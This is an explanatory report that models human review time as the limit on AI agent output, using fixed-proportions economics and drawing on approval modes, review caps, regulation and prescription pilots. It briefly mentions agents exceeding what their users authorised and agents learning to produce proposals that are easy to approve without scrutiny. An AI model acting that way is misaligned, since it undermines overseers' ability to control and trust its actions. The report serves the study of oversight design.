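# Human review time as the limit on AI agent deployment: the fixed-proportions model and its tests

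## Human sign-off for AI agents and production with fixed proportions

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making purchases. Many organisations require a person to approve some of these actions before the agent takes them. If a person must approve each action, does adding compute (the processor time agents run on) increase output?

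In the simplest model, adding compute increases output until reviewers run out of time, after which more compute adds nothing. Economists have a standard function for inputs that work only in fixed proportions, and it fits this case closely. Compute produces proposals, reviewer time turns proposals into permitted actions, and the scarcer of the two limits output. It is less clear whether the function describes real reviewers, partly because it assumes a lot about how people review, and partly because "output" can mean two different things here.

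### Agents and approval requests

Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, also from Anthropic, gives a working definition: a model that directs its own processes and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. The model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and the vendor, assigning a category and submitting the expense through the company's system. Only the submission changes the company's records, and whoever sets up the agent can require confirmation before it. A *gated action* is one that an agent may not carry out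 until a person has approved it.

Coding agents ask for sign-off through a prompt on the programmer's screen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve once, approve and stop further questions about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve and hand later approvals to an automated classifier, or refuse. A user who refuses can send the agent a reason, and the agent continues working. The second option matters when measuring reviewer time, because one review then permits an unlimited number of later actions in the same code repository.

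An agent's configuration determines which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls in Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox restricts what the agent can technically reach, and an approval policy determines when it must stop for the user's approval. In the preset for ordinary projects, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but it stops for approval before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Two programmers who configure the same agent differently can therefore face very different numbers of approval requests on the same task.

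A person can also approve a whole plan instead of each action. Anthropic added Plan Mode to Claude Code because a task may involve dozens of actions, and users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. In this mode the agent first presents its full plan, and the user edits or approves it before the agent changes any code. The user then judges the strategy and may never see the individual commands, although Claude Code also lets users approve a plan and still check every edit.

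The person can instead wait and check finished work. Claude Code has a setting for this too, in which the agent edits files in the working folder without asking first and the user then reads a line-by-line listing of the changes. Anthropic recommends it to users who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each edit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend a version called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all of it together, so that the reviewer can evaluate related actions side by side. Checking finished work can block only actions that have not happened yet. If a team requires approval before new code enters its product, the check gates that entry but not the hundred edits that led up to it.

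These arrangements use reviewer time very differently. Ten minutes spent reviewing a plan may cover forty actions, or fifteen seconds per action, even though nobody looked at each action for that long. Calculations of reviewer time per action must therefore use a single unit of review. Otherwise, a change in what people check can look like a gain in how fast they check it.

There is wide agreement that humans cannot keep approving every action an AI agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points based on the action's risk and reversibility. It cites a Singapore government framework that reserves approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set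 by the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The fixed-proportions model concerns the approver, who no longer does the work but can still delay it.

### The Leontief function

Suppose a bicycle workshop receives 40 wheels and 15 frames a day. The wheels are enough for 20 bicycles and the frames for 15, so the workshop builds 15. With 400 wheels a day, it would still build 15. This is an example of a *Leontief* or *fixed-proportions* production function, in which output equals the smallest amount that any single input would allow.

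For agents that need approval, the two inputs are compute and reviewer time:

output = min(K/k, H/h)

Here K is the compute available in a period, and k is the compute an agent uses to produce one gated action. H is *review capacity*, the reviewer minutes available in the same period, and h is *review time per action*, the reviewer minutes one gated action uses. Agents can propose K/k actions, and reviewers can review H/h, the *ceiling*. While K/k is below H/h, each extra unit of compute adds 1/k actions and extra reviewer time adds none. Once K/k exceeds H/h, each extra reviewer minute adds 1/h actions and extra compute adds none. A company that wants no idle input must buy compute and reviewer time in the ratio k to h, hence the name "fixed proportions". Cheaper or faster models lower k, so they don't help a company already at its ceiling unless they also make proposals quicker to review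 or reduce how many a task requires.

The function is named after the economist Wassily Leontief, who studied how much of other industries' output each industry uses to produce its own. He published this input–output work in 1941 as *The Structure of the American Economy, 1919–1929*. Leontief wrote the function for flows, relating input per unit of time to output per unit of time, but textbooks often illustrate it with a stock of parts. The flow version is the right one for reviewers because an hour in which no request arrives can't be saved for the next day, although unanswered requests do pile up. The formula gives average rates and leaves out how long a request waits. It also treats a team of reviewers who serve many agents as a single total of minutes.

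Economists already apply this form to work with AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a Leontief function for the firm with two inputs, the labour that manages AI and the labour that does tasks by hand. The derivation holds the firm's AI strategy and job design fixed, and a different design would give different proportions. The closest published match to the formula above is in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), where Naito argues that substantive review is possible only if the volume of outputs, multiplied by the reviewer time each needs "at the required depth", stays within the reviewer time available. Dividing both sides by the time per output gives the ceiling H/h. Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and the institution cannot hold back the flow. A company that runs its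 own agents can slow them down, so it would exceed its ceiling only by choosing to produce more.

How far the Leontief function is from other production functions depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More exactly, it is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when the rate at which one can stand in for the other, with output held constant, changes by one percent. In the Leontief function it is zero. In the Cobb–Douglas function it is one, and output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power: (K/k)^a × (H/h)^(1−a), where a is a weight between zero and one. The constant-elasticity (CES) function contains both as special cases:

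output = [a(K/k)^ρ + (1−a)(H/h)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with elasticity 1/(1−ρ)

The CES function approaches Cobb–Douglas as ρ goes to zero and Leontief as ρ goes to minus infinity. Suppose the weights are equal, K/k starts equal to H/h, and compute doubles while reviewer time stays the same. Output rises by 41 percent under Cobb–Douglas, by 33 percent with an elasticity of one half, and not at all under Leontief. With unlimited compute, Cobb–Douglas output grows without bound, whereas with an elasticity of one half it can at most double. Any elasticity below one produces a ceiling, even without strictly fixed proportions. Under Leontief, output reaches the ceiling at a finite amount of compute, while with an elasticity between zero and one it only approaches the ceiling.

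### Approved and safe throughput

A person can approve an action without examining it. *Approved throughput* is the number of actions signed off per period, and *safe throughput* is the number that someone examined to the standard the deployment requires. Pressing a key takes a second, while working out what a database command will do may take ten minutes, so the same reviewers can sign off far more actions than they can examine. People who call review a bottleneck usually mean the limit on examinations, but the software enforces only the limit on sign-offs.

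*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds on this gap by comparing the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, which corresponds to H/h if h is the time for a real examination. They argue that reviewers understand what they sign while agents generate decisions no faster than that. Far beyond that rate, reviewers rely on proxies such as passing automated tests, which Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review. They also claim that verification abruptly stops working as a basis for decisions once the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to reconstruct what a change does. They reason from stated conditions, including that the organisation favours speed over depth, and measure neither the threshold nor the abruptness. Their point about records does not depend on such measurements. The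 log contains the same approval event whether the reviewer read the code or glanced at the test result, so nobody can infer safe throughput from a count of approvals.

Published figures have the same limitation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a press report that Minions, a system of coding agents at the payments company Stripe, produces more than 1,300 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for acceptance) a week. The book points out that this number does not show how thorough the review was, which defects got through, or whether human review ever changed a verdict. At best, it measures the rate of approved changes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers who train agents on user approval as a sign of success may end up rewarding proposals that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

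*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of output that an institution can check. Machines do a fraction m of the checking at any scale, and people do the rest, using a fixed amount of human capacity per item. If human capacity covers only a fraction c of the load that falls on people, the checked share is m + (1−m)c. With m at 0.2 and c at 0.5, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Without machine checking, the share is the number of actions people can examine, H/h, divided by the number agents produce, K/k. Each time compute doubles and human capacity stays fixed, this share halves and the number of examined actions stays at H/h, even if approvals keep pace with output.

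Even that flat line may be optimistic. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five approval requests and reads each one carefully with a reviewer who is also asked about routine actions, and who by the three-hundredth request is clicking from habit and lets a malicious action through. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but if people do behave this way, safe throughput falls as requests increase, which no Leontief function allows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agent activity that exceeds what humans can review, and warns that it can persist long before any visible failure.

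### What the model assumes

The formula depends on three assumptions: review time per action is constant, nothing replaces it, and no gated action proceeds without it.

Review time plainly varies between single actions, since a test run and a change to a live customer database do not take equally long to judge. This matters little if the mix of actions is stable, because h can then be an average. It matters more if h depends on the load, so that reviewers with a long list spend less time on each item. H/h then rises with demand, and approved throughput has no fixed ceiling. Better models may also change h. Naito divides the work on each item into classifying what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on the judgment. He expects better models to reduce only the time for judging, largely because reviewers who rarely find errors check less. A fall in h can therefore be a real saving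 or a decline in care, and H/h rises in both cases.

The makers of coding agents have already dropped the assumption that nothing replaces review time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and current versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode unless the settings specify another. OpenAI offers a reviewer agent for Codex as an option, but the user is the default reviewer. Both products substitute compute for human review time. The substitution is nearly complete for approved throughput, but for safe throughput it depends on how many harmful actions the reviewing model stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests in which auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, though 52 cases is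 a small sample. Anthropic considers the mode an improvement on having no prompts, but not a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems. However, the mode should be compared with the review that people actually perform, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of manual prompts.

The remaining assumption is that agents cannot bypass human approval where it is required. Software can enforce this quite strictly. Unless configured otherwise, Claude Code's unattended runs refuse any action that would need approval. But the people who control the approval requirement can also remove it, and both companies provide a setting that skips the prompts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many will do so, because the pressure to save money favours deployment without verification as tasks become cheaper to automate and more expensive to verify. In that case,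 H/h would still limit the number of actions that anyone examines, but K/k would determine the number that agents carry out.

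## The ceiling when every action needs a fixed amount of review

Suppose a company's agents propose gated actions that each need 2 minutes of a reviewer's time and 0.1 GPU-hour of compute (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Four reviewers supply 240 minutes every hour, and a cluster of 100 processors supplies 100 GPU-hours. The reviewers can handle 240/2 = 120 actions an hour and the cluster can support 100/0.1 = 1,000, so the company completes 120. Those 120 actions use 12 GPU-hours and leave 88 unused.

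| Reviewers | GPU-hours per hour | Actions review allows | Actions compute allows | Output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 2,000 | 120 |
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 34 | 100 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling compute would add no actions, but a fifth reviewer would add 30 an hour. The company would need 2,000 reviewer minutes an hour, or just over 33 reviewers, to use the whole cluster. The 34th reviewer would add only 10 actions an hour because the cluster can run at most 1,000, and a 35th would add none.

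These figures assume that reviewers approve everything. Refusals take time too, so if reviewers refuse one proposal in ten, their 120 reviews produce 108 completed actions. A better model that gets 95 percent of its proposals accepted would raise that to 114, with the same reviewers still spending 2 minutes per review. This is one way model quality still matters at the ceiling, though the gain is small and completed actions cannot exceed 120.

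### Shadow prices

The *shadow price* of an input is the extra value gained from one more unit of it. To derive it here, let v be the value of a completed action and n the number of actions per hour. The company wants vn to be as large as possible while staying within both limits:

2n ≤ 240 (reviewer minutes)

0.1n ≤ 100 (GPU-hours)

Let λ be the shadow price of a reviewer minute and μ the shadow price of a GPU-hour. An input the company doesn't use up has a shadow price of zero. Each action takes 2 reviewer minutes and 0.1 GPU-hours, which together must be worth the action's value v, so 2λ + 0.1μ = v. At 120 actions an hour the company has compute to spare, so μ = 0 and λ = v/2. If an action is worth $10, a reviewer minute is worth $5 and a reviewer-hour $300. As a check, the 240 reviewer minutes used each hour are worth $1,200 at $5 each, which equals the value of 120 actions.

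With more than 33⅓ reviewers, extra reviewer time is worth nothing and an extra GPU-hour is worth v/0.1, or $100. At exactly 33⅓ reviewers, neither input has a single shadow price, because adding more of either one alone doesn't increase output, but losing some of either one reduces it.

The $300 is also the most the company should pay for another reviewer-hour. If reviewers cost $80 an hour, the company should hire up to 34, since the 34th allows 10 extra actions worth $100. So a ceiling far below what compute allows shouldn't last in a company that can hire freely. If one does last, either the company can't find or train reviewers fast enough, or the next actions are worth much less than $10. At $80 an hour, hiring another reviewer loses money once an extra action is worth less than $2.67. The ceiling is fixed in the short run, but over a few years it depends on wages and the value of agents'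 work.

Spare compute can still be useful. With 120 actions an hour and 100 GPU-hours, each action could use 0.83 GPU-hour, more than eight times the present amount, without reducing the number of actions. The agents could draft several versions of each action and submit the best. This may make each action more valuable, which would also raise the shadow price of reviewer time.

### Several kinds of action

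Few agents propose only one kind of action. Suppose that risky actions take 6 minutes to review and routine ones take 1. The same 240 minutes allow any combination of R risky and S routine actions for which

6R + S ≤ 240

The limit is now a line that runs from 40 risky actions and no routine ones to 240 routine actions and no risky ones. The reviewers can also handle mixes in between, such as 20 risky and 120 routine. Each risky action takes the place of six routine ones.

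To choose a point on the line, the company should rank actions by value per review minute. Suppose a reviewed risky action is worth $30 and a reviewed routine one $8, both net of the harm that reviewers fail to catch. The risky action yields $5 per review minute, and the routine one yields $8. An hour spent only on risky actions therefore produces $1,200, while an hour spent only on routine ones produces $1,920. If the company moves six minutes of review from one risky action to six routine ones, it loses $30 and gains $48. The same kind of swap improves any plan that leaves a higher-ranked request waiting while reviewers work on a lower-ranked one.

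The number of requests can also be a limit. If only 150 routine requests arrive in an hour, the reviewers should take all of them and spend the remaining 90 minutes on 15 risky ones, for a total of $1,650. An extra reviewer minute would then go to risky actions, so the shadow price of reviewer time is $5 a minute instead of $8. If compute were also scarce, the company would subtract the cost of each action's compute, priced at μ, from the action's value, then rank actions by the remaining value per reviewer minute.

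This ranking holds when actions can't go ahead without review. Some companies instead let unreviewed actions go ahead and have reviewers check as many as they can. A review is then worth the harm it prevents. Suppose a risky action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50,000 of damage, a routine one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1,000, and reviewers catch 80 percent of harmful actions. Reviewing the risky action prevents $40 of expected damage, or $6.67 a minute, while reviewing the routine one prevents 8 cents. Reviewers should then take the risky actions first, which reverses the ranking. Advice to "prioritise high-risk actions" therefore suits companies that let unreviewed actions go ahead, but may be wrong for companies that block them.

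The line also shows how an average can mislead. If 20 percent of actions are risky, the average review takes 2 minutes and the ceiling is 120 actions an hour, as in the first example (24 risky and 96 routine). If the risky share doubles to 40 percent, the average rises to 3 minutes and the ceiling drops to 80, although the reviewers work just as fast. If the company in the first example lets software approve all the routine actions, its reviewers can examine 40 risky actions an hour instead of 24, even though their total sign-offs fall from 120 to 40.

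### When the load keeps growing

The worked example holds demand still. Naito adds growth to his version of the condition, V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of outputs, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. He assumes that the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g every year, while hiring and training add a constant amount to capacity, equal to a fraction a of its starting level. If capacity starts at s times the load, the load overtakes it in the year t that solves

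(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

A review office with twice the capacity it needs, a load growing 30 percent a year and no hiring runs out of capacity after 2.6 years. If it hires enough people each year to add 15 percent of its initial capacity, it lasts 4.7 years. Without later hiring, doubling its capacity at the start would add another 2.6 years, and Naito calculates that even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would add only 11.4. Halving the growth rate to 15 percent would extend the original 2.6 years to 5. Naito concludes that more reviewers and better tools only postpone the overload, and that institutions have to slow the growth of what they admit for review.

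The algebra is right, and Naito calls it elementary, but the conclusion depends on capacity growing by a constant amount while load compounds. He also shows that if capacity compounds too, load overtakes it only if load grows faster. Naito doubts that a trained workforce could grow as fast as AI-assisted output. That is plausible for a patent office with a budget set by law, but less clear for a company that earns $300 from each extra reviewer-hour, since growth in its agents' output would help pay for more review. Such a company is limited by how quickly it can recruit and train people, and Naito has no data on that.

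His simulation has a similar weakness. Across 100,000 random draws of the parameters, an institution that relies only on enhancing supervision exceeds its capacity in year 5 in the median case. But the draws assume that volume grows by 10 to 27 percent a year and review time per item by 10 to 40 percent, so the assumed load grows by 21 to 78 percent a year. Naito says there is no direct evidence on the growth of review time per item. When he sets that growth to zero, a limit that lets volume no more than double keeps the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. The five-year figure therefore mostly reflects the assumptions, and whether h, the review time per item, is rising matters a great deal.

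Naito's account of what happens beyond the limit is more useful for gated agents. Let V be the number of outputs, p the probability that an output contains an error, and d the probability that review detects it. Reviewers then catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). With 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 2 percent and 80 percent detection, they catch 16 errors and miss 4. Suppose that volume doubles and detection falls to 50 percent because reviewers are rushing. They now catch 20 errors and miss 20. Missed errors have risen fivefold, but the institution can count only the caught errors, which have risen by a quarter. Naito's evidence that hurried review catches less comes from patent examiners, who search less and grant more when they have fewer hours per application.

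AI systems could do the checking, and a person could verify them by reviewing a random sample of their decisions. Naito argues that human time would still be the limit, because a checking system makes errors too, so somebody must verify it, and where a person is accountable the chain of checks has to end with that person. But the size of the sample depends on how precise the estimate must be and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no error, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten million.

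To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the reviewers would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no errors, which would take 1,000 hours at 2 minutes each. They would also have to start again whenever the agents or their tasks changed much. So sampling is a good answer to Naito's objection for common errors but a poor one for the rare, severe errors he is worried about.

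Naito argues that in high-stakes fields people care about the total number of serious failures. In his example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Someone who cares about harm per application would call that an improvement, since each approval is safer and there are three times as many of them. The formula min(K/k, H/h) can't settle this disagreement because it gives the number of actions that reviewers can examine, not the number of harmful ones that is acceptable.

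### The claimed threshold

Romanchuk and Bondar make a stronger claim than Naito, that review stops working altogether past some rate. They define *authority* as the formal right to make a decision, and *capacity* as the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong, well enough to answer for it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision with binding effects has gone through without anyone having both. They restrict the argument to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, such as merging code, deploying it or making a payment.

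Romanchuk and Bondar write G for the rate at which agents generate decisions and H for the rate at which a person can verify them (their H is H/h in this report's notation). Verification gets worse once G exceeds H. Once G exceeds τH, where τ is a threshold that varies between deployments, each decision gets less than the minimum time needed to understand it. They call this a phase transition rather than a gradual loss of quality. They give no value for τ and say their argument relies only on its existence.

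But Romanchuk and Bondar need to show that the abrupt drop in safe throughput exists, and the worked example suggests that it depends on how reviewers divide their time. Suppose that understanding a decision takes at least 2 minutes and that agents generate 240 decisions an hour. If the four reviewers spend equal time on every decision, each decision gets one minute and they understand none of them. Safe throughput then drops abruptly from 120 an hour to zero, as Romanchuk and Bondar claim. If the reviewers instead examine 120 decisions properly and approve the other 120 without examining them, the policy isn't a good one, but safe throughput stays at 120.

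The drop is also more gradual because some decisions need more review than others. If reviewers divide their time equally among 160 decisions an hour, each decision gets 90 seconds. That is enough for the routine actions in the earlier example, which need 1 minute, but far too little for the risky ones, which need 6 minutes. As the rate rises, one kind of decision after another gets too little review, starting with the most complicated.

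The definition of H has a smaller problem. If H is the fastest rate at which a person can verify decisions, then with equal shares any rate above H already leaves too little time, and τ is one. For verification to worsen gradually between H and τH, as Romanchuk and Bondar describe, H has to be a comfortable pace that leaves some slack. Either reading could be true of a particular team. An organisation could test this by inserting known errors into the approval stream at different request rates and plotting how many the reviewers catch. A sharp drop at some rate would support Romanchuk and Bondar's account, and a steady decline would count against it.

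Their conclusion also depends on a stated condition, that the organisation prefers speed to careful review. Without that preference, reviewers can keep spending 2 minutes on each review while the agents wait, which is the fixed-proportions ceiling. The same team ends up in the responsibility vacuum if it is told to put speed first.

### Whether more automated checks help

Software teams usually respond to overloaded reviewers by adding automated checks to continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests each code change before anyone merges it. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that these extra checks make the vacuum worse. Each one gives the reviewer another pass or fail signal but no more time. Reading these signals is much quicker than reading the change itself, so a reviewer under pressure relies on them more and inspects fewer changes directly. Over time the team gets used to approving changes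 this way, and reviewers lose both the habit of looking at the code and the practical access they need to understand it. Their verification rate then falls even though the team has the same number of people and hours.

The paper doesn't claim that the checks are faulty. A CI run may correctly show that the existing tests pass, but it can't show that those tests are sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted. The paper cites older research on people's reliance on automated cues to support the shift of attention, but it doesn't measure whether teams with more checks read less code.

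The argument leaves out two effects of automated checks. First, checks can take over work that reviewers used to do by hand. Romanchuk and Bondar note that before CI, reviewers often ran the tests themselves. If that took half a minute of each 2-minute review, automating it leaves the same 90 seconds for reading the change and raises the ceiling from 120 to 160 changes an hour. A team could instead keep the ceiling at 120 and spend the extra half minute reading. Second, checks can reject proposals before anyone sees them. If agents generate 160 changes an hour and the checks reject a quarter, reviewers have time for the remaining 120. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, these rejections lower G.

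They also treat understanding as what needs protecting, but a company may care more about how much harm gets through. Suppose reviewers alone catch 60 percent of harmful changes. The company adds checks that catch 70 percent, and the reviewers, now less attentive, catch 40 percent of the remainder. The share that gets through falls from 40 percent to 18 percent, even though the reviewers understand less of what they sign. This assumes that the changes the checks miss are no harder for a person to spot than the others, and they may well be harder. Still, the example shows that a product can become safer even as it becomes less clear who is responsible for it.

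*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, recommends two kinds of automation that don't fit the argument well. The first is automated policy that handles low-risk, reversible actions, so that people see only actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, new or uncertain. The second is tools that search, cluster and summarise the agents' logs for reviewers. These tools help reviewers find the relevant evidence, whereas a green tick gives them a reason not to look. But people can also come to trust a summary without checking it, so the tools might end up having the effect that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, and the number of automated signals alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

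One part of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument still holds. Better tools and better-trained reviewers speed up verification by some factor, but the number of agents can grow by a larger one. As long as one person must understand each decision individually, enough agents will make decisions faster than that person can review them. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation. It can slow its agents to the speed of review, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or give automated systems the authority to decide and accept the liability itself. The first option keeps the approval rules but gives up the extra output that more agents would bring, while the other two change who answers for the decisions.

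### Where the fixed ratio comes from

A legislature, a regulator or a manager decides how much of an agent's work a person has to read and how many people have to read it. Reading does take some minimum time, since nobody can read a 500-line code change in ten seconds, but nothing about an agent's action requires 2 minutes of review in the way that a bicycle's design requires two wheels.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, sets an unusually explicit review requirement for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Users may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as a face scan at a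 door. EU or national law may also waive the double check where it finds it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which account for many of the likely users.

The requirement will not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers postponed the rules for these systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late.

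Once the article applies, compute cannot legally replace the second person, so the elasticity of substitution between compute and people is zero. The article sets the number of people but not how long each check must take. If each check takes 2 minutes, an identification uses 4 minutes of review, and four reviewers can clear 60 an hour. If each takes 20 seconds, they can clear 360. How much safety the second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Two people who each catch 80 percent of false matches would together miss 4 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but they will tend to make the same mistakes when they look at the same blurry image and the same confidence score.

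Utah has a rule that changes the ratio as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's description of the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalated.

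Suppose that one physician's review takes 5 minutes (the company gives no figure). The rule then requires 10 minutes per prescription in the first stage, 5 in the second and half a minute in the third, plus the flagged cases. An hour of physician time covers 6 prescriptions at the start and up to 120 at the end, entirely because the rule changes. Only the first stage contains gated actions, because in the later stages the patient gets the prescription whether or not a physician has reviewed it. A backlog in the second stage would therefore delay the discovery of mistakes but not treatment.

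The company said that the first two stages would last at least four and eight weeks, and that moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With so few patients, these checks can detect only fairly common problems. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The company chose acne treatment partly because its risks are low and well understood, which makes it a sensible place to accept that uncertainty.

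In an earlier Utah pilot, the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 190 common medications. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI handles renewals in that class by itself, except for uncertain cases, which it passes to a physician. At 5 minutes each, the initial reviews take about 21 hours per class, however many renewals follow. That averages 75 seconds per renewal over 1,000 renewals and less than a second over 100,000. Because the initial review happens only once per class, the fixed-proportions formula applies only to the uncertain cases. Nolla's 10 percent sample keeps the proportion fixed, so ten times as many prescriptions would still need ten times as much physician time.

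In these cases a public authority decides how much review each decision needs. A company that sets its own approval rules can change the ratio whenever it likes. Whether it chooses well is a separate question from how the ceiling is calculated.

### Caps on reviewer load

An organisation can also enforce the strict model's fixed ratio by capping each reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. A cap of 30 reviews per reviewer-hour has the same effect as setting h at 2 minutes: four reviewers handle at most 120 actions an hour, and any further actions wait. Without the cap, the reviewers might speed up and approve 300.

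Caps for different levels of risk have to be set together because they draw on the same reviewer's time. If a reviewer can handle either 10 risky actions or 60 routine ones in an hour, two separate caps would allow 10 risky and 60 routine actions in the same hour, which is two hours of work. A single budget of review minutes avoids this, with each risky action using 6 minutes and each routine one using 1.

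Naito proposes such a budget for review institutions. His cap limits the total hours reviewers spend, for example to 100 a week, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. Because the cap counts hours actually spent, it holds even when someone misjudges how long an item will take. A difficult item uses more of the 100 hours, and the office finishes fewer items. The cap protects reviewers' time but doesn't limit the backlog, which grows indefinitely if work keeps arriving faster than they can finish it. Naito shows that if demand grows by a fixed percentage every year and the cap stays the same, the share of demand the institution can admit must shrink towards zero. A patent office would have to turn people away or make them wait, while a company with its own agents can pause them but loses the value of their work.

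Neither kind of cap ensures that people use the time they have. A reviewer with 2 minutes for each action can still approve it in five seconds. The Australian report therefore recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch, but it gives no numbers for a sustainable load. Naito suggests that an institution use its own records to plot daily workload against missed defects and wrongful approvals for each type of task, then set the cap below the point at which errors start to rise. Planted errors also take up review time. If one item in fifty is a test, the four reviewers in the worked example spend 2.4 of their 120 reviews an hour on tests.

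## Theory in which the amount of review per action can be chosen

The strict ceiling assumes that a person checks every action. Many companies could instead have people check the work only at certain points, and the review time per action, h, would then depend on how far apart those points are. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, revised October 2026) models this choice.

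### Checking only the end of a chain

In their model, a firm makes its product through a fixed sequence of steps and needs all of them, so production is Leontief across steps. A worker can do a step, AI can do it and a worker can check the result, or AI can do it and pass its output unchecked to the next AI step. A *chain* is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a worker checks only the last output. For example, AI may fetch data, analyze it and write a report, and a data scientist checks only the report.

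A longer chain needs no extra checks, so verification is a fixed cost of the chain. But a longer chain is more likely to fail, and after a failure the AI starts again and the worker checks again. If one check takes t minutes and the steps succeed independently with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected review time is

review time per chain = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes, every step succeeds with probability 0.95, and workers notice every failure. Reviewing one step then takes 2/0.95, or about 2.1, minutes on average, so reviewing five steps separately takes about 10.5 minutes. If the five steps are instead checked together as a chain, they all succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the review takes about 2.6 minutes in total. Review time per step keeps falling until the chain has about 20 steps, when it reaches 17 seconds. Beyond that length, the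 extra failures outweigh the time saved, and a chain of 89 or more steps needs more review per step than checking each step separately.

Demirer and colleagues treat AI as free once the firm has a subscription. Compute matters more if the firm has a fixed amount of it, because workers discover a failure only at the end of the chain and every attempt runs every step. The table uses the four reviewers and 100 GPU-hours from the earlier example. Each step counts as one action in that example and uses 0.1 GPU-hour per run.

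| Steps per chain | Review minutes per completed step | Steps per hour review allows | Steps per hour compute allows | Output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.11 | 114 | 950 | 114 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 464 | 774 | 464 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 637 | 663 | 637 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 860 | 358 | 358 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 617 | 129 | 129 |

Each row uses compute and review in fixed proportions, but the company can choose between rows. Moving from single steps to chains of eight uses more compute per completed step and far less reviewer time, so the company can substitute compute for review even though no single row allows it. No chain length brings review below 17 seconds a step, so even with unlimited compute the four reviewers could support at most 860 steps an hour. A more reliable model would raise that limit. If each step succeeded with probability 0.99, the best chain would have about 100 steps, and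 the same reviewers could support almost 4,400 steps an hour.

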